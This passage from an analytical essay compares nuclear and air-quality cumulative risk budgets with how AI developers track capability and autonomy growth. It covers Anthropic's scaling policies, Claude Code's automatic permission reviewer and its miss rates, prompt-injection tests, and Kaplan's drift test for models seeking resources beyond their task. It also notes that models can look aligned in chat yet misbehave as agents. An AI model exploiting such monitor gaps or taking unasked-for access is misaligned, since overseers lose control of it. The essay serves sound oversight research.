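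The baseline is roughly the concentration when the first large new source in the area applies for a permit. Each later applicant has to model its own plant's pollution together with everything else that has used part of the increment. In an ordinary area, a plant that adds 8 micrograms and another that adds 7 at the same spot leave 5 for later plants. A third plant that would add 6 can't get a permit unless it or an existing source reduces emissions.

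Plants don't have separate allowances, so the first applicant could take most of the increment. But a permit doesn't move the baseline, so the increment is a true cumulative budget. It is weak at the start, because smaller sources that grow before the first large application become part of the baseline and use up none of it.

In 2010 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted a rule that let applicants skip the cumulative analysis for fine particles if their own contribution was small enough. A federal appeals court threw out the exemption in 2013, after the EPA conceded that the rule left permitting authorities too little discretion to require the analysis. Where an area has almost used up its increment, even a small contribution can push the total over it.

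The EPA has also changed which particles the increments cover. The original increments covered all suspended dust. In 1993 the EPA replaced them with increments for particles smaller than 10 micrometres, and in 2010 it added increments for particles smaller than 2.5 micrometres. The 2010 increments came with new baseline dates, so fine particles from earlier growth counted as background.

The two sides can agree on a unit and still disagree about how much of the budget is left. In the early 2000s, EPA modelling showed that sulphur dioxide had exceeded the increments in Theodore Roosevelt National Park in North Dakota. The state's modelling, which treated the baseline differently, showed no violation.

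### How AI developers count change

AI developers have mostly used accumulated change to decide when to test again, without limiting the total. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has revised its voluntary safety policy several times since 2023. The first version required tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute and every three months. Effective compute multiplies the computing power used in training by the efficiency of the algorithms, so tripling both raises it ninefold.

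Other developers picked different multiples. In its first framework, from December 2023, OpenAI called for tests at every doubling of effective compute. Google DeepMind, in its May 2024 framework, aimed to test at every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model.

In an October 2024 review, Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. In response, it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. The policy had also mentioned a sixfold safety buffer for scaling, but the tests in one domain were not designed to establish it, and Anthropic's techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The three-day delay probably didn't matter, but the longer interval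 doubled the time over which untested changes could accumulate.

The October 2024 version also made the starting point explicit. It required a comprehensive assessment if a model was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one, wording that Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept. That meant a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Anthropic measured these improvements in calendar time because it had no metric for their effect.

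Measuring the rise in effective compute from the last assessed model is much better than measuring it from the previous model. Suppose each new model has 1.5 times the effective compute of its predecessor. No single step comes near a fourfold rise, but the cumulative increases since the last assessment are 1.5, 2.3, 3.4 and 5.1 times, so the fourth model needs an assessment. The count then restarts, and the rule never sets a maximum. Five fourfold rises would multiply effective compute by 1,024 and require five assessments.

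The assessments did compare models with fixed capability thresholds that Anthropic had defined in advance, such as the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. A model that crossed a threshold required stronger safeguards. But by February 2026, Anthropic found it increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence that a model had crossed the researcher threshold, and the assessments were more subjective than it wanted. It rewrote the policy later that month.

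### What Anthropic's current policy requires

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as the newest on 2 December. It does not require a test when compute grows by a set multiple. Instead, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. If it determines that a model used only inside the company poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

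A system card, the document that accompanies a model's release, can count as the earlier public analysis. The point of comparison can therefore move forward with each release, although at least somebody has written down that model's risks.

A reporting schedule fixed in months also allows more change between reports when progress speeds up. In Anthropic's illustration, effective compute grows 9-fold in a year at the ordinary pace of progress and 81-fold at twice that pace. In six months, it would grow threefold at the ordinary pace and ninefold at the faster one. The old fourfold trigger would have required an assessment after less than four months at the faster pace. The separate analyses could fill that gap, but only if Anthropic decides that a model is significantly more capable.

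The current policy contains one measure with a historical baseline. The policy's threshold for automated AI research can be met if progress in AI capabilities reaches, or Anthropic expects it to reach, twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed significantly to the research. "Sustained" means over at least three model generations. Automation must also be a plausible main cause, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

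In November 2026, Anthropic reached different conclusions about this threshold for a single model and for the overall trend. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 recorded Anthropic's uncertain judgement that the model had not met the threshold. In a securities filing the next day, Anthropic stated that the company had met it, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. The two statements are consistent because the second isn't about that model alone.

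Meeting the threshold requires an outside review if the Risk Report covering such a model has significant redactions, but it doesn't automatically stop development. Anthropic also commits to delaying development until it has a strong safety argument, but only while it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It includes that condition because, if one developer paused alone, those with weaker protections could set the pace of development.

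The thresholds have also changed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated definitions for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. The new definitions aren't necessarily looser, but anyone comparing models from before and after the revision has to apply the same definitions to both.

### A waiting period for each model

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a pause but calls for legislation to slow the process by which AI models help build better ones. Among other rules, he proposes a speed limit that would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

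A waiting period limits how quickly one step can follow another. If each new model depended on the previous one, a 60-day wait would allow about six steps a year and a 90-day wait about four. Neither wait limits the size of a step or the total change. Four steps that each doubled some capability would multiply it by 16 in a year, and four that each quadrupled it would multiply it by 256.

Much would also depend on how regulators interpreted "significantly greater". A series of small improvements would eventually trigger a new wait only if regulators compared each model with the last one that had gone through a wait, rather than with its immediate predecessor.

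Anthropic has begun a voluntary version with a wait of 14 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects that this is far too short, because the waits would add up to only 84 days over six more generations of Claude.

Even that sum may overstate the delay, because research continues with older models during each wait. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated the delay with a forecasting model. A 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians with wide uncertainty, and the longer-wait estimates generously assume that the rule starts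 in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. Lifland supports the proposal but wants a longer wait.

The table compares the rules. For the Clean Air Act, it uses the annual sulphur dioxide increment in an ordinary area.

| Rule | Starting point | Limit or trigger for one step | Limit on the total | What resets the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC guide | Present risk of the plant | Normally 10 per million reactor-years | 100 per million reactor-years, with some flexibility | Nothing, but lower risk restores room |
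| Clean Air Act | Pollution at the first large permit application | Whatever remains of the increment | 20 micrograms per cubic metre above baseline | Nothing, but lower emissions restore room |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Previous evaluation | New tests after a fourfold rise in compute, and every three months | None on accumulated change | Each evaluation |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Last model with a comprehensive assessment | New assessment after a fourfold rise or six months | None on accumulated change | Each comprehensive assessment |
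| Anthropic, July 2026 | Models with a published risk analysis | New analysis if significantly more capable, plus regular reports | None on accumulated change | Each published analysis |
| Amodei's proposal | Earlier frontier models | Wait of 60 to 90 days | None from the wait itself | Each model that starts a new wait |

### Why the older budgets are easier to enforce

Factory owners, states and courts all interpret micrograms per cubic metre the same way. Core damage frequency is more abstract, but operators and the NRC use a shared method to calculate it. Effective compute was the closest equivalent for AI developers, but it measures what goes into a model rather than what the model does. Discretion doesn't yet have a unit, even one that measures only inputs.

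The nuclear limits also rest on an accepted account of harm. The NRC derives them from a safety goal that a plant should add no more than 0.1% to the other risks the public faces. It endorses standards for the risk models and expects operators to report unresolved peer-review findings. The models are still incomplete, since they can't explicitly calculate how a badly run organisation affects the chance of an accident. But when an operator and a regulator disagree, they can usually identify which assumption they disagree about.

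It is harder to agree on whether an AI model has reached a limit. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined models that Anthropic had in July. METR, an outside evaluator with access to extensive non-public data, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A budget would face this problem at every release, because its limit cannot be enforced while the parties disagree about whether a model has reached it.

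The older rules also give an authority the power to refuse the next step. The NRC can reject an application, and a permitting authority can turn down a factory that would exceed the increment. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated officer make the final decision on a Risk Report, and some cases require extra approvals. Outside reviewers can publish their disagreement but can't block a model. Anthropic can also change the policy with its board's approval, after consulting a trust that helps oversee the company. It issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026.

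Amodei's proposed legislation would let the government block releases and internal training that pose an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports that power but expects contested judgement calls, because the science of risk assessment is too immature to settle them. Once an agency had decided which models were covered, it could enforce a 60-day wait mostly by checking dates. To enforce a cumulative budget, it would also have to measure how far each model had moved from the starting point.

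## How much discretion AI systems are given

A cumulative budget for discretion would need a quantity that rises when people let an AI system do more without asking. Nuclear and air-quality regulators had agreed on what to measure. There are several candidate measures for AI agents, which are models with tools that let them act as well as answer.

| Quantity | What it captures | How it can mislead |
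|---|---|---|
| Time worked without a person | How long nobody is steering | A faster model does more in the same time |
| Share of actions approved automatically | How often people give up the chance to refuse | Someone who approves everything by hand grants just as much |
| Interventions per session | How often people actually step in | The number falls if the agent improves, but also if people stop paying attention |
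| Reversibility of actions | How much lasting damage a mistake could do | A small share of a growing number of actions can be a large number |
| Access to money and credentials | What an agent could do, even if it hasn't yet | Access alone doesn't show whether a person must approve its use |
| Published autonomy scales | The overall division of work between person and agent | Levels can't be added up, and one product can span several |

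### Counts, shares and totals

The number of human checks can rise while the share of decisions checked falls. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents in chemistry, suggests dividing the number of mandatory human checks by the number of consequential decisions. Suppose an office assistant makes 20 such decisions in a session and must ask about 4 of them, while its successor makes 200 and must ask about 10. The share of decisions checked falls from 20% to 5%, and the number made without a check rises from 16 to 190. A cumulative budget would have to count something like the number of unchecked decisions, weighted by what each puts at stake.

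*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) measures the share of tasks an agent completes with no more than a set number of human interventions. Using the same tasks and security policy each time makes agents comparable. But an agent can raise its score by finding plans that avoid actions that need approval, so measured autonomy can rise even if nobody has loosened the rules.

Approval counts are also informative only if reviewers examine the proposals. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if approvals are a formality, an agent has more autonomy than its settings suggest. It recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. Testers can also check whether reviewers notice errors by inserting proposals that contain a material error and blocking them before they take effect.

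*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) rates autonomy on five levels, from a user who directs the work (level 1) to one who only observes (level 5). It places chat assistants at levels 1 to 3 and agents that operate a web browser at levels 4 to 5, but a single product can offer ordinary chat at level 1 and a research mode at levels 3 to 5. The steps between levels aren't necessarily equal, so a budget couldn't add them. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes autonomy (independence from the user) from capability (performance on tests), but finds that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability tests.

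### Anthropic's study of agents in use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) measured several of these quantities in real use. Some of its data came from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. Anthropic can follow those sessions from start to finish. The rest came from agents that other companies had built on Claude, for which Anthropic could examine only individual tool calls (single actions such as running a command or sending a message).

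For Claude Code, the study measured how long each turn lasted, from when the agent started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. The 99.9th percentile, the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, or roughly 20% a month. The rise was smooth across model releases, so a reviewer checking for a jump at each release would have found none. Anthropic infers that better models weren't the only cause, and suggests that heavy users had also come to trust the tool and give it more ambitious work.

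The figure declined somewhat after mid-January, possibly because the number of users doubled by mid-February. That growth could lower the figure without anyone granting less discretion. Suppose the new users contributed as many turns as the existing users, but none of the very long ones. The longest 0.1% of all turns would then be the longest 0.2% of the existing users' turns, and the 99.9th percentile would drop to what had been their 99.8th. A budget based on this percentile would appear to have regained some room only because more people had joined.

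Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The more experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving every action to watching the agent and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, although experienced users may also set harder tasks that need more correction. By contrast, a different measure, interventions per session, fell from 5.4 to 3.3 among Anthropic's own staff between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

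Claude Code also limited its own discretion by stopping to ask for clarification. It did this more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. How much discretion it exercised therefore depended partly on the model's own tendency to ask, as well as on the user and the product's settings.

Anthropic had Claude rate 998,481 tool calls made by agents that other companies had built. Claude scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and Anthropic averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. A risk of 1 meant an error would have no consequences, and 10 meant it could cause substantial harm. The autonomy scale ran from following explicit instructions to operating independently. Cryptocurrency trading for profit averaged 7.7 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for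 autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Most actions were low-risk, about 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible.

These ratings are useful for comparing actions, but they wouldn't support a budget. Anthropic didn't define each point on the scale, so an autonomy score of 8 doesn't mean twice as much autonomy as a 4. It couldn't tell whether the trades were real or simulated, and some of the riskiest groups looked like security tests. Manual checks showed that Claude had sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so 73% is probably too high. Even 0.8% amounts to about 8,000 actions in this sample. A newer Claude might also rate the same actions differently, so the scores could change even if the agents didn't.

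A later Anthropic study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), came closer to measuring who decides what. It used a model to list the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which commands to run. Claude took about 5 actions per instruction from a novice and about 12 per instruction from an expert. Deleting a database and renaming a file could still count equally as execution decisions.

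### Longer tasks and parallel agents

The length of a turn is too narrow a measure because one person can run several agents at once. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports the total time that each person's agents spent working in Codex, OpenAI's counterpart to Claude Code. On 11 June 2026, the median total among OpenAI employees was 2.5 hours, and the 99th percentile was about 71 hours. Three agents working around the clock would reach 72 hours even if no turn lasted longer than an hour.

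The share of individual Codex users who made at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours or more also rose, from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. A model estimated these times for a sample of 0.1% of users who had allowed OpenAI to train on their data, so the trend is more informative than the exact figures. The Next Web notes that every statistic in the study comes from OpenAI, which profits from the product. Anthropic's usage studies have the same limitation.

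*Intelligence Impact Quotient (IIQ)* (2026) combines an agent's unsupervised steps and hours of active work into one score. It multiplies each by a chosen weight, adds them, and takes the logarithm of one plus the total. This may suit its purpose of measuring AI's effect on an organisation, but the score would make a poor budget because going from 1,000 units of unsupervised activity to 2,000 raises it by about as much as going from 10 to 20.

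### Access to tools and money

Outside researchers don't need a developer's private records to measure what agents can access. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), written at the UK AI Security Institute, catalogued 177,436 publicly available tools that connect agents to other software. Tools for changing something, such as editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The number of published packages with tools that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

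Downloads of the packages rose from 80,000 to 14 million over roughly the same period, so the change in shares greatly understates the growth in total access. But a download doesn't mean an agent used the tool, and the count omits private tools. Stein also distinguishes the actions available to an agent from its autonomy, which depends on how people configure it. For example, an agent that can send money but must ask permission every time has access without much discretion.

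Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, measured something closer to discretion by testing what a permission system would allow. In one of their tasks, an agent must read a landlord's notice and update a standing rent payment. The researchers offer the permission system that necessary update, along with calls that the task doesn't need, such as redirecting another payment to a stranger's account. They weight each unneeded call by the harm it could do:

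- 1 for a reversible read or draft that affects only the user
- 3 for a reversible action that affects someone else
- 9 for an irreversible action that affects only the user
- 27 for an irreversible action that affects someone else or moves money

The score is the weight of the unneeded calls the system allows, divided by the weight of all the unneeded calls on offer. For example, if nine harmless reads have a combined weight of 9 and one payment to a stranger has a weight of 27, the total is 36. A system that allows only the reads scores 9/36, or 25%. One that allows only the payment scores 27/36, or 75%, even though it allows far fewer calls.

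Sharma and colleagues tested five systems, including Claude Code's automatic review, on 97 tasks and found that the systems left widely different amounts of unneeded permission open. Neither the rate of successful attacks nor the share of tasks completed predicted how much. Unneeded permission is one of the more promising units for a budget because it measures authority that an agent holds but hasn't used. However, the scores changed with the model making the permission decisions, and again when the researchers repeated the same questions. Anyone using the scores for a budget would also have to justify treating one payment as equal to 27 reads.

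### From manual approval to automatic review

Claude Code's permissions have widened in steps. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, it originally asked for approval by default before every file write and command. Users who found this tedious could pre-approve commands or turn off the checks altogether. In March 2026, Anthropic added an optional "auto mode", in which a second model reviews actions in the user's place.

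According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reading files and editing them within the project need no review. Other actions, such as running commands or using outside services, go to the second model, which first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement and reasons at length only about actions that look dangerous. This model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue it into approving an action. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user.

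Anthropic tested the process on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted, and the process missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully reviewed every action.

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the main individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that the following week it would also become the default for new sessions in most of its other Claude apps on those plans. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive terminal and code-editor sessions on all plans. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists exceptions that still started in manual mode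 as of 12 November, including sessions launched by scripts and a configuration for health data.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the evidence for the August change. The company hired 1,053 paid testers for a programming study and, partway through each session, replaced the command in one approval request with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only 6 that the check would have allowed. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

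The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. But real users also approved 97% of requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks switched off. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of that gap.

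Anthropic also commissioned a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against the company's newest models in auto mode. The average success rate was only 0.09% with the checks switched off, so nearly all of the resistance came from the models themselves. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a commentary on the announcement, Willison (2026) agrees that automatic review is better than constant requests for approval, but wants more independent confirmation. Willison notes that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and doubts that any such check could stop a malicious software package disguised as a routine part of running tests.

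Other developers have made similar changes. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) cites documentation for automatic review in two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code.

### Safer steps and a growing total

The case for the August change is strong if the alternative is approval as most people practise it. Tired users catch few dangerous commands, and some respond to constant approval requests by turning off every check. Auto mode also suspends pre-approvals broad enough to let an agent run almost anything. For those users, the new default probably reduced Claude Code's discretion in practice.

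Yet none of these tests measures the total discretion granted since the original arrangement, so each comparison can favour the new arrangement while the range of actions that need no human approval keeps growing. Claude Code must ask before doing much more than reading files in manual mode, but in auto mode it can do almost everything without asking, subject to the automatic check and except for a few actions that always require a person.

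The standard of comparison can also drift. Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of requests in March and 97% in August. The two figures may not cover the same users or requests, but if people do become less attentive, a new arrangement can outperform them more easily. Comparing each new arrangement with its users' current habits can then miss a gradual decline, just as comparing each machine setting with the previous one can miss a gradual shift.

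More activity could eventually cancel the benefit of a better check. In the experiment, testers let through 910 dangerous commands and the automatic check let through 116. At those rates, total misses would be equal if agents attempted about eight times as many dangerous commands under automatic review. If the gap in Anthropic's flagged sessions held for all sessions, about 2.6 times as many sessions would cancel the benefit. Growth on that scale is realistic, since Johnston and colleagues found that weekly Codex users increased more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026. Some of that growth would have happened under manual approval too, but a cumulative budget would have to count all of it.

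### The same permission with an abler model

An agent with the same permissions can achieve more as its ability improves. Suppose two models may run any number of commands without approval, and a single mistake ruins the task. If the older model gets each step right 95% of the time, it has an even chance of completing a plan of about 14 steps. The newer model, at 99%, has the same chance of completing one of about 69 steps, which is five times as long.

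Sharma and colleagues also note that a more capable agent might try to use authority that its predecessor never did. Anthropic's February study compared the longest Claude Code turns, about 42 minutes at the 99.9th percentile, with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The comparison is inexact because the first figure is the agent's working time and the second is a person's. Anthropic still concluded that its models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them. If so, effective discretion can grow as users learn to delegate more, even without a new model or permission.

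At least one developer has treated the same permission as riskier for a stronger model. Hall, writing for the news site 9to5Mac, reports that OpenAI at one point kept the most powerful version of GPT-5.6 out of auto mode as an extra precaution.

The reviewing model changes too. Since March, Anthropic has given it more information and new rules, partly in response to attacks devised by the testing firm Apollo Research. Its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. A better reviewer reduces what an agent can do unchecked, but a more capable agent can also accomplish more with the actions that pass. A budget based only on permission settings would not reflect either change, because the setting would stay at "auto". A developer could detect them only by rerunning the same tasks under the same setting with each new agent and each new reviewer.

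## Measuring changes in disposition from one model to the next

A developer can rerun the same tasks on a new model and compare its score with the earlier model's. Before counting a difference as drift, the developer has to know how large a difference chance alone could produce.

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Jerry Kaplan of Stanford University presents a test for dispositions with a stated precision. Its 30 questions on self-interest test whether a model declines resources, access, autonomy or influence beyond what its task needs. Accepting them is close to taking discretion that nobody granted, which earlier research has covered poorly. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two studies of self-preservation that used acute crisis scenarios and did not test whether models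 acquire resources.

### How Kaplan's test works

Each of the 30 questions comes in six wordings, which makes 180 prompts. A separate model, Llama 3.3 70B, classifies each reply as seeking the extra resource, declining it or hedging. Only declining counts as aligned. Drift is the change in the share of aligned replies, in percentage points.

Kaplan compares the two models' answers in pairs, prompt by prompt, so differences in difficulty between questions largely cancel out. The six wordings of a question tend to get similar answers, so Kaplan treats the test as 30 independent questions rather than 180.

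Every model answers the whole set twice. The true difference between two samples of the same model is zero, so this null test shows how much apparent drift is noise. Across 40 model versions and settings, the two samples typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40, the number expected by chance.

The test must also respond when a model really has changed. Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical questions and answers, and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from 0% to 100%. Kaplan measured drift from the version trained only on correct answers, because fine-tuning can change a model even when the content is harmless. When Qwen answered without reasoning first, that version's refusal rate on harmful requests was 31 points lower than the original model's. Successive commercial models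 have no such reference version, so comparing them measures the total change without showing its cause.

### The smallest change the test can detect

Kaplan reports the minimum detectable drift for an 80% chance of detection. The calculation starts from the standard error, which is the standard deviation that the measured drift would have if someone repeated the whole test many times. A two-sided test at the 5% level signals a change when the measured drift exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true drift were exactly that large, noise would hide it half the time. It has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger for the test to catch it 80% of the time:

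minimum detectable drift = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error

A 90% chance of detection requires a drift 1.16 times as large.

The smallest drift the test could detect was about 3 points in Qwen with reasoning on, and 6.5 to 11 points in Qwen with reasoning off and in Llama, which has no reasoning phase. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving the minimum detectable drift takes four times as many questions. Detecting a 1.5-point drift in Qwen with reasoning on would take about 120 questions instead of 30. Detecting a 5-point drift in the noisier settings would take 50 to 140 questions.

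Even a perfectly consistent judge would help much less, shrinking the standard error by at most about 8%. When the judge, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 600 replies a second time, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. Its inconsistency accounted for 2% to 16% of the variability in the comparisons, and most of the rest came from the tested models' own randomness.

Detecting a change in rare behaviour takes far more data. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from 0.9% requires about 4,000 independent replies from each model. A developer would need a test that large to notice that a new model oversteps its authority in nine tasks per thousand instead of four.

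The null test also does not measure variation between servers, because both samples came from the same one. When Kaplan ran the unmodified Qwen on different servers, its scores varied by up to about 3 points, as much as the smallest drift the test could detect. Someone comparing a new model with a score recorded years earlier could mistake such a difference for drift. A developer that has kept the old model can avoid this by running it again beside the new one.

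Combining several dispositions into one score can hide a change too. In a preliminary run covering seven dispositions, a model trained entirely on harmful advice scored 2.6 points lower overall, which was within the noise, but its self-interest score had fallen by about 18 points. Kaplan then wrote new questions on self-interest, and the score on those dropped by 12 points.

### Drift that disappears when the model reasons

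Kaplan warns mainly about models that reason step by step before they answer. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of aligned self-interest replies compared with the version trained only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training data | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
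| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

At 75% harmful advice, the same trained Qwen model showed about 1 point of drift with reasoning on and 30 with it off. A tester who used only the default setting, with reasoning on, would have concluded that drift was probably under 3 points, which was correct only for that setting.

Readings of Qwen's internal activity confirmed that the training had changed the model. When 75% of the advice was harmful, the reading associated with power-seeking moved 71% as far as it did at 100%. But training on correct advice had already moved that reading about twice as far as the harmful content then moved it, without making the model's answers less aligned. An internal reading can therefore show that a model has changed without showing that the change is harmful.

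In a separate experiment at 75% harmful advice, 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the drift, cutting the measured amount from 21 points to 5. Kaplan suggests that the training, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning, or that reasoning restores the effect of its original safety training. Operators often shorten or switch off reasoning to save time and money, which could expose the drift after the model has passed its tests. Kaplan therefore recommends testing models both with and without reasoning.

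A ceiling effect explains part of the difference. With reasoning on, the version trained on correct advice gave the aligned answer 97% of the time, leaving little room to measure a shift towards more restraint. A modest shift the other way can also leave most answers unchanged. Grading replies from 1 to 7 didn't help, because 97% of that version's replies got the top grade.

The ceiling can't explain all of the difference between the drops with reasoning on and off. With reasoning off, the share of aligned replies fell from about 88% to 57%, which cut the odds of an aligned reply to less than a fifth of their earlier value. With reasoning on, the share started at 97%, so the same proportional cut in the odds would have lowered it by about 12 points, but it fell by only 1.2.

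The ceiling also helps explain why the test looked most precise with reasoning on. Yes-or-no results vary least when nearly all of them are the same, so the standard error was small. As a result, the minimum detectable drift was smallest in the setting where the test missed a large change in the model. Kaplan advises writing questions on which the model's starting score is well away from both ends of the scale.

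These results come from two small models that Kaplan changed deliberately, mostly with one training run for each share of harmful advice. The test might miss more or less of the drift in larger models. It also relies on chat questions about what a model would do, without giving the model a chance to take extra access. Kaplan cites an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which further safety training made a model look aligned in chat, but it still misbehaved when acting as an agent. An office assistant could decline extra access when asked about it and still take it during a task.

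### Changes across real releases

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Moving Target*, compared three successive generations of four open model lines (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). They gave all twelve models the same 200 questions from each of five benchmarks, which cover truthfulness, social bias, toxicity and refusals. Scores rose or fell by an average of 8.0 points per generation, compared with the 2.2 points their model predicted from sampling noise.

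That noise figure assumes that answers are independent, but each model answered every question under three prompts. If the three prompts added no information beyond one, the noise would be √3 times as large, or about 3.8 points, and the observed change would still be more than twice that. Some of the change may reflect how models lay out their answers, since one prompt invited step-by-step reasoning but the models could write only 64 tokens.

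The changes had no common direction. Of the 40, 19 were declines, and Qwen's score on one bias benchmark rose by 24 points in one generation and fell by 22 in the next. None of the benchmarks tests autonomy, and the largest model had only 12 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The study shows that developers shouldn't assume that a new model will score the same as the old one, but it doesn't estimate how discretion changes.

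*The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (Bosnjakovic, 2026) found that newer models usually did better than their predecessors. The models filled in blanks in short passages by choosing among five options, which ranged from a sound response to a defined failing such as flattering the user. Across four pairs of major versions, the newer model showed less of the failing in 26 of 30 comparisons. GPT-5 did better than GPT-4.1 in 7 of 8, Gemini 2.5 Flash better than 2.0 Flash in 8 of 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 7 of 8, and Grok 4 Fast better than Grok 3 mini in 4 of 6.

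Bosnjakovic applied a sign test, which treats each comparison as a coin toss. Thirty fair tosses would produce at least 26 heads about 3 times in 100,000. When the direction isn't fixed in advance, it is usual to count equally lopsided results in the other direction too, which doubles the probability to about 6 in 100,000.

But the 30 comparisons are not independent, because they come from only four pairs of models and the study's dimensions overlap. Five of the dimensions measure forms of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, so a model that has become less sycophantic will probably improve on several at once. If all the dimensions moved together, each pair would count as a single coin toss. All four pairs shifted in the same direction overall, which would happen by chance one time in eight. The evidence is stronger than that if the dimensions are partly independent,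 but much weaker than the sign test implies.

The comparison has other weaknesses. A sign test counts a tiny improvement the same as a large one, and Bosnjakovic ran each test only once, so nobody knows how many of the small differences would recur. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Haiku 4.5 also belong to different size tiers. In point releases, the smaller updates between major versions, the newer model had less of the failing in just 12 of 22 comparisons, about what chance would give. But those comparisons come from only three pairs of models, too few to rule out a trend.

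Even from a firm result, we could infer little about discretion, because a less sycophantic model might refuse unwise requests more often or might more readily act against its user's wishes.

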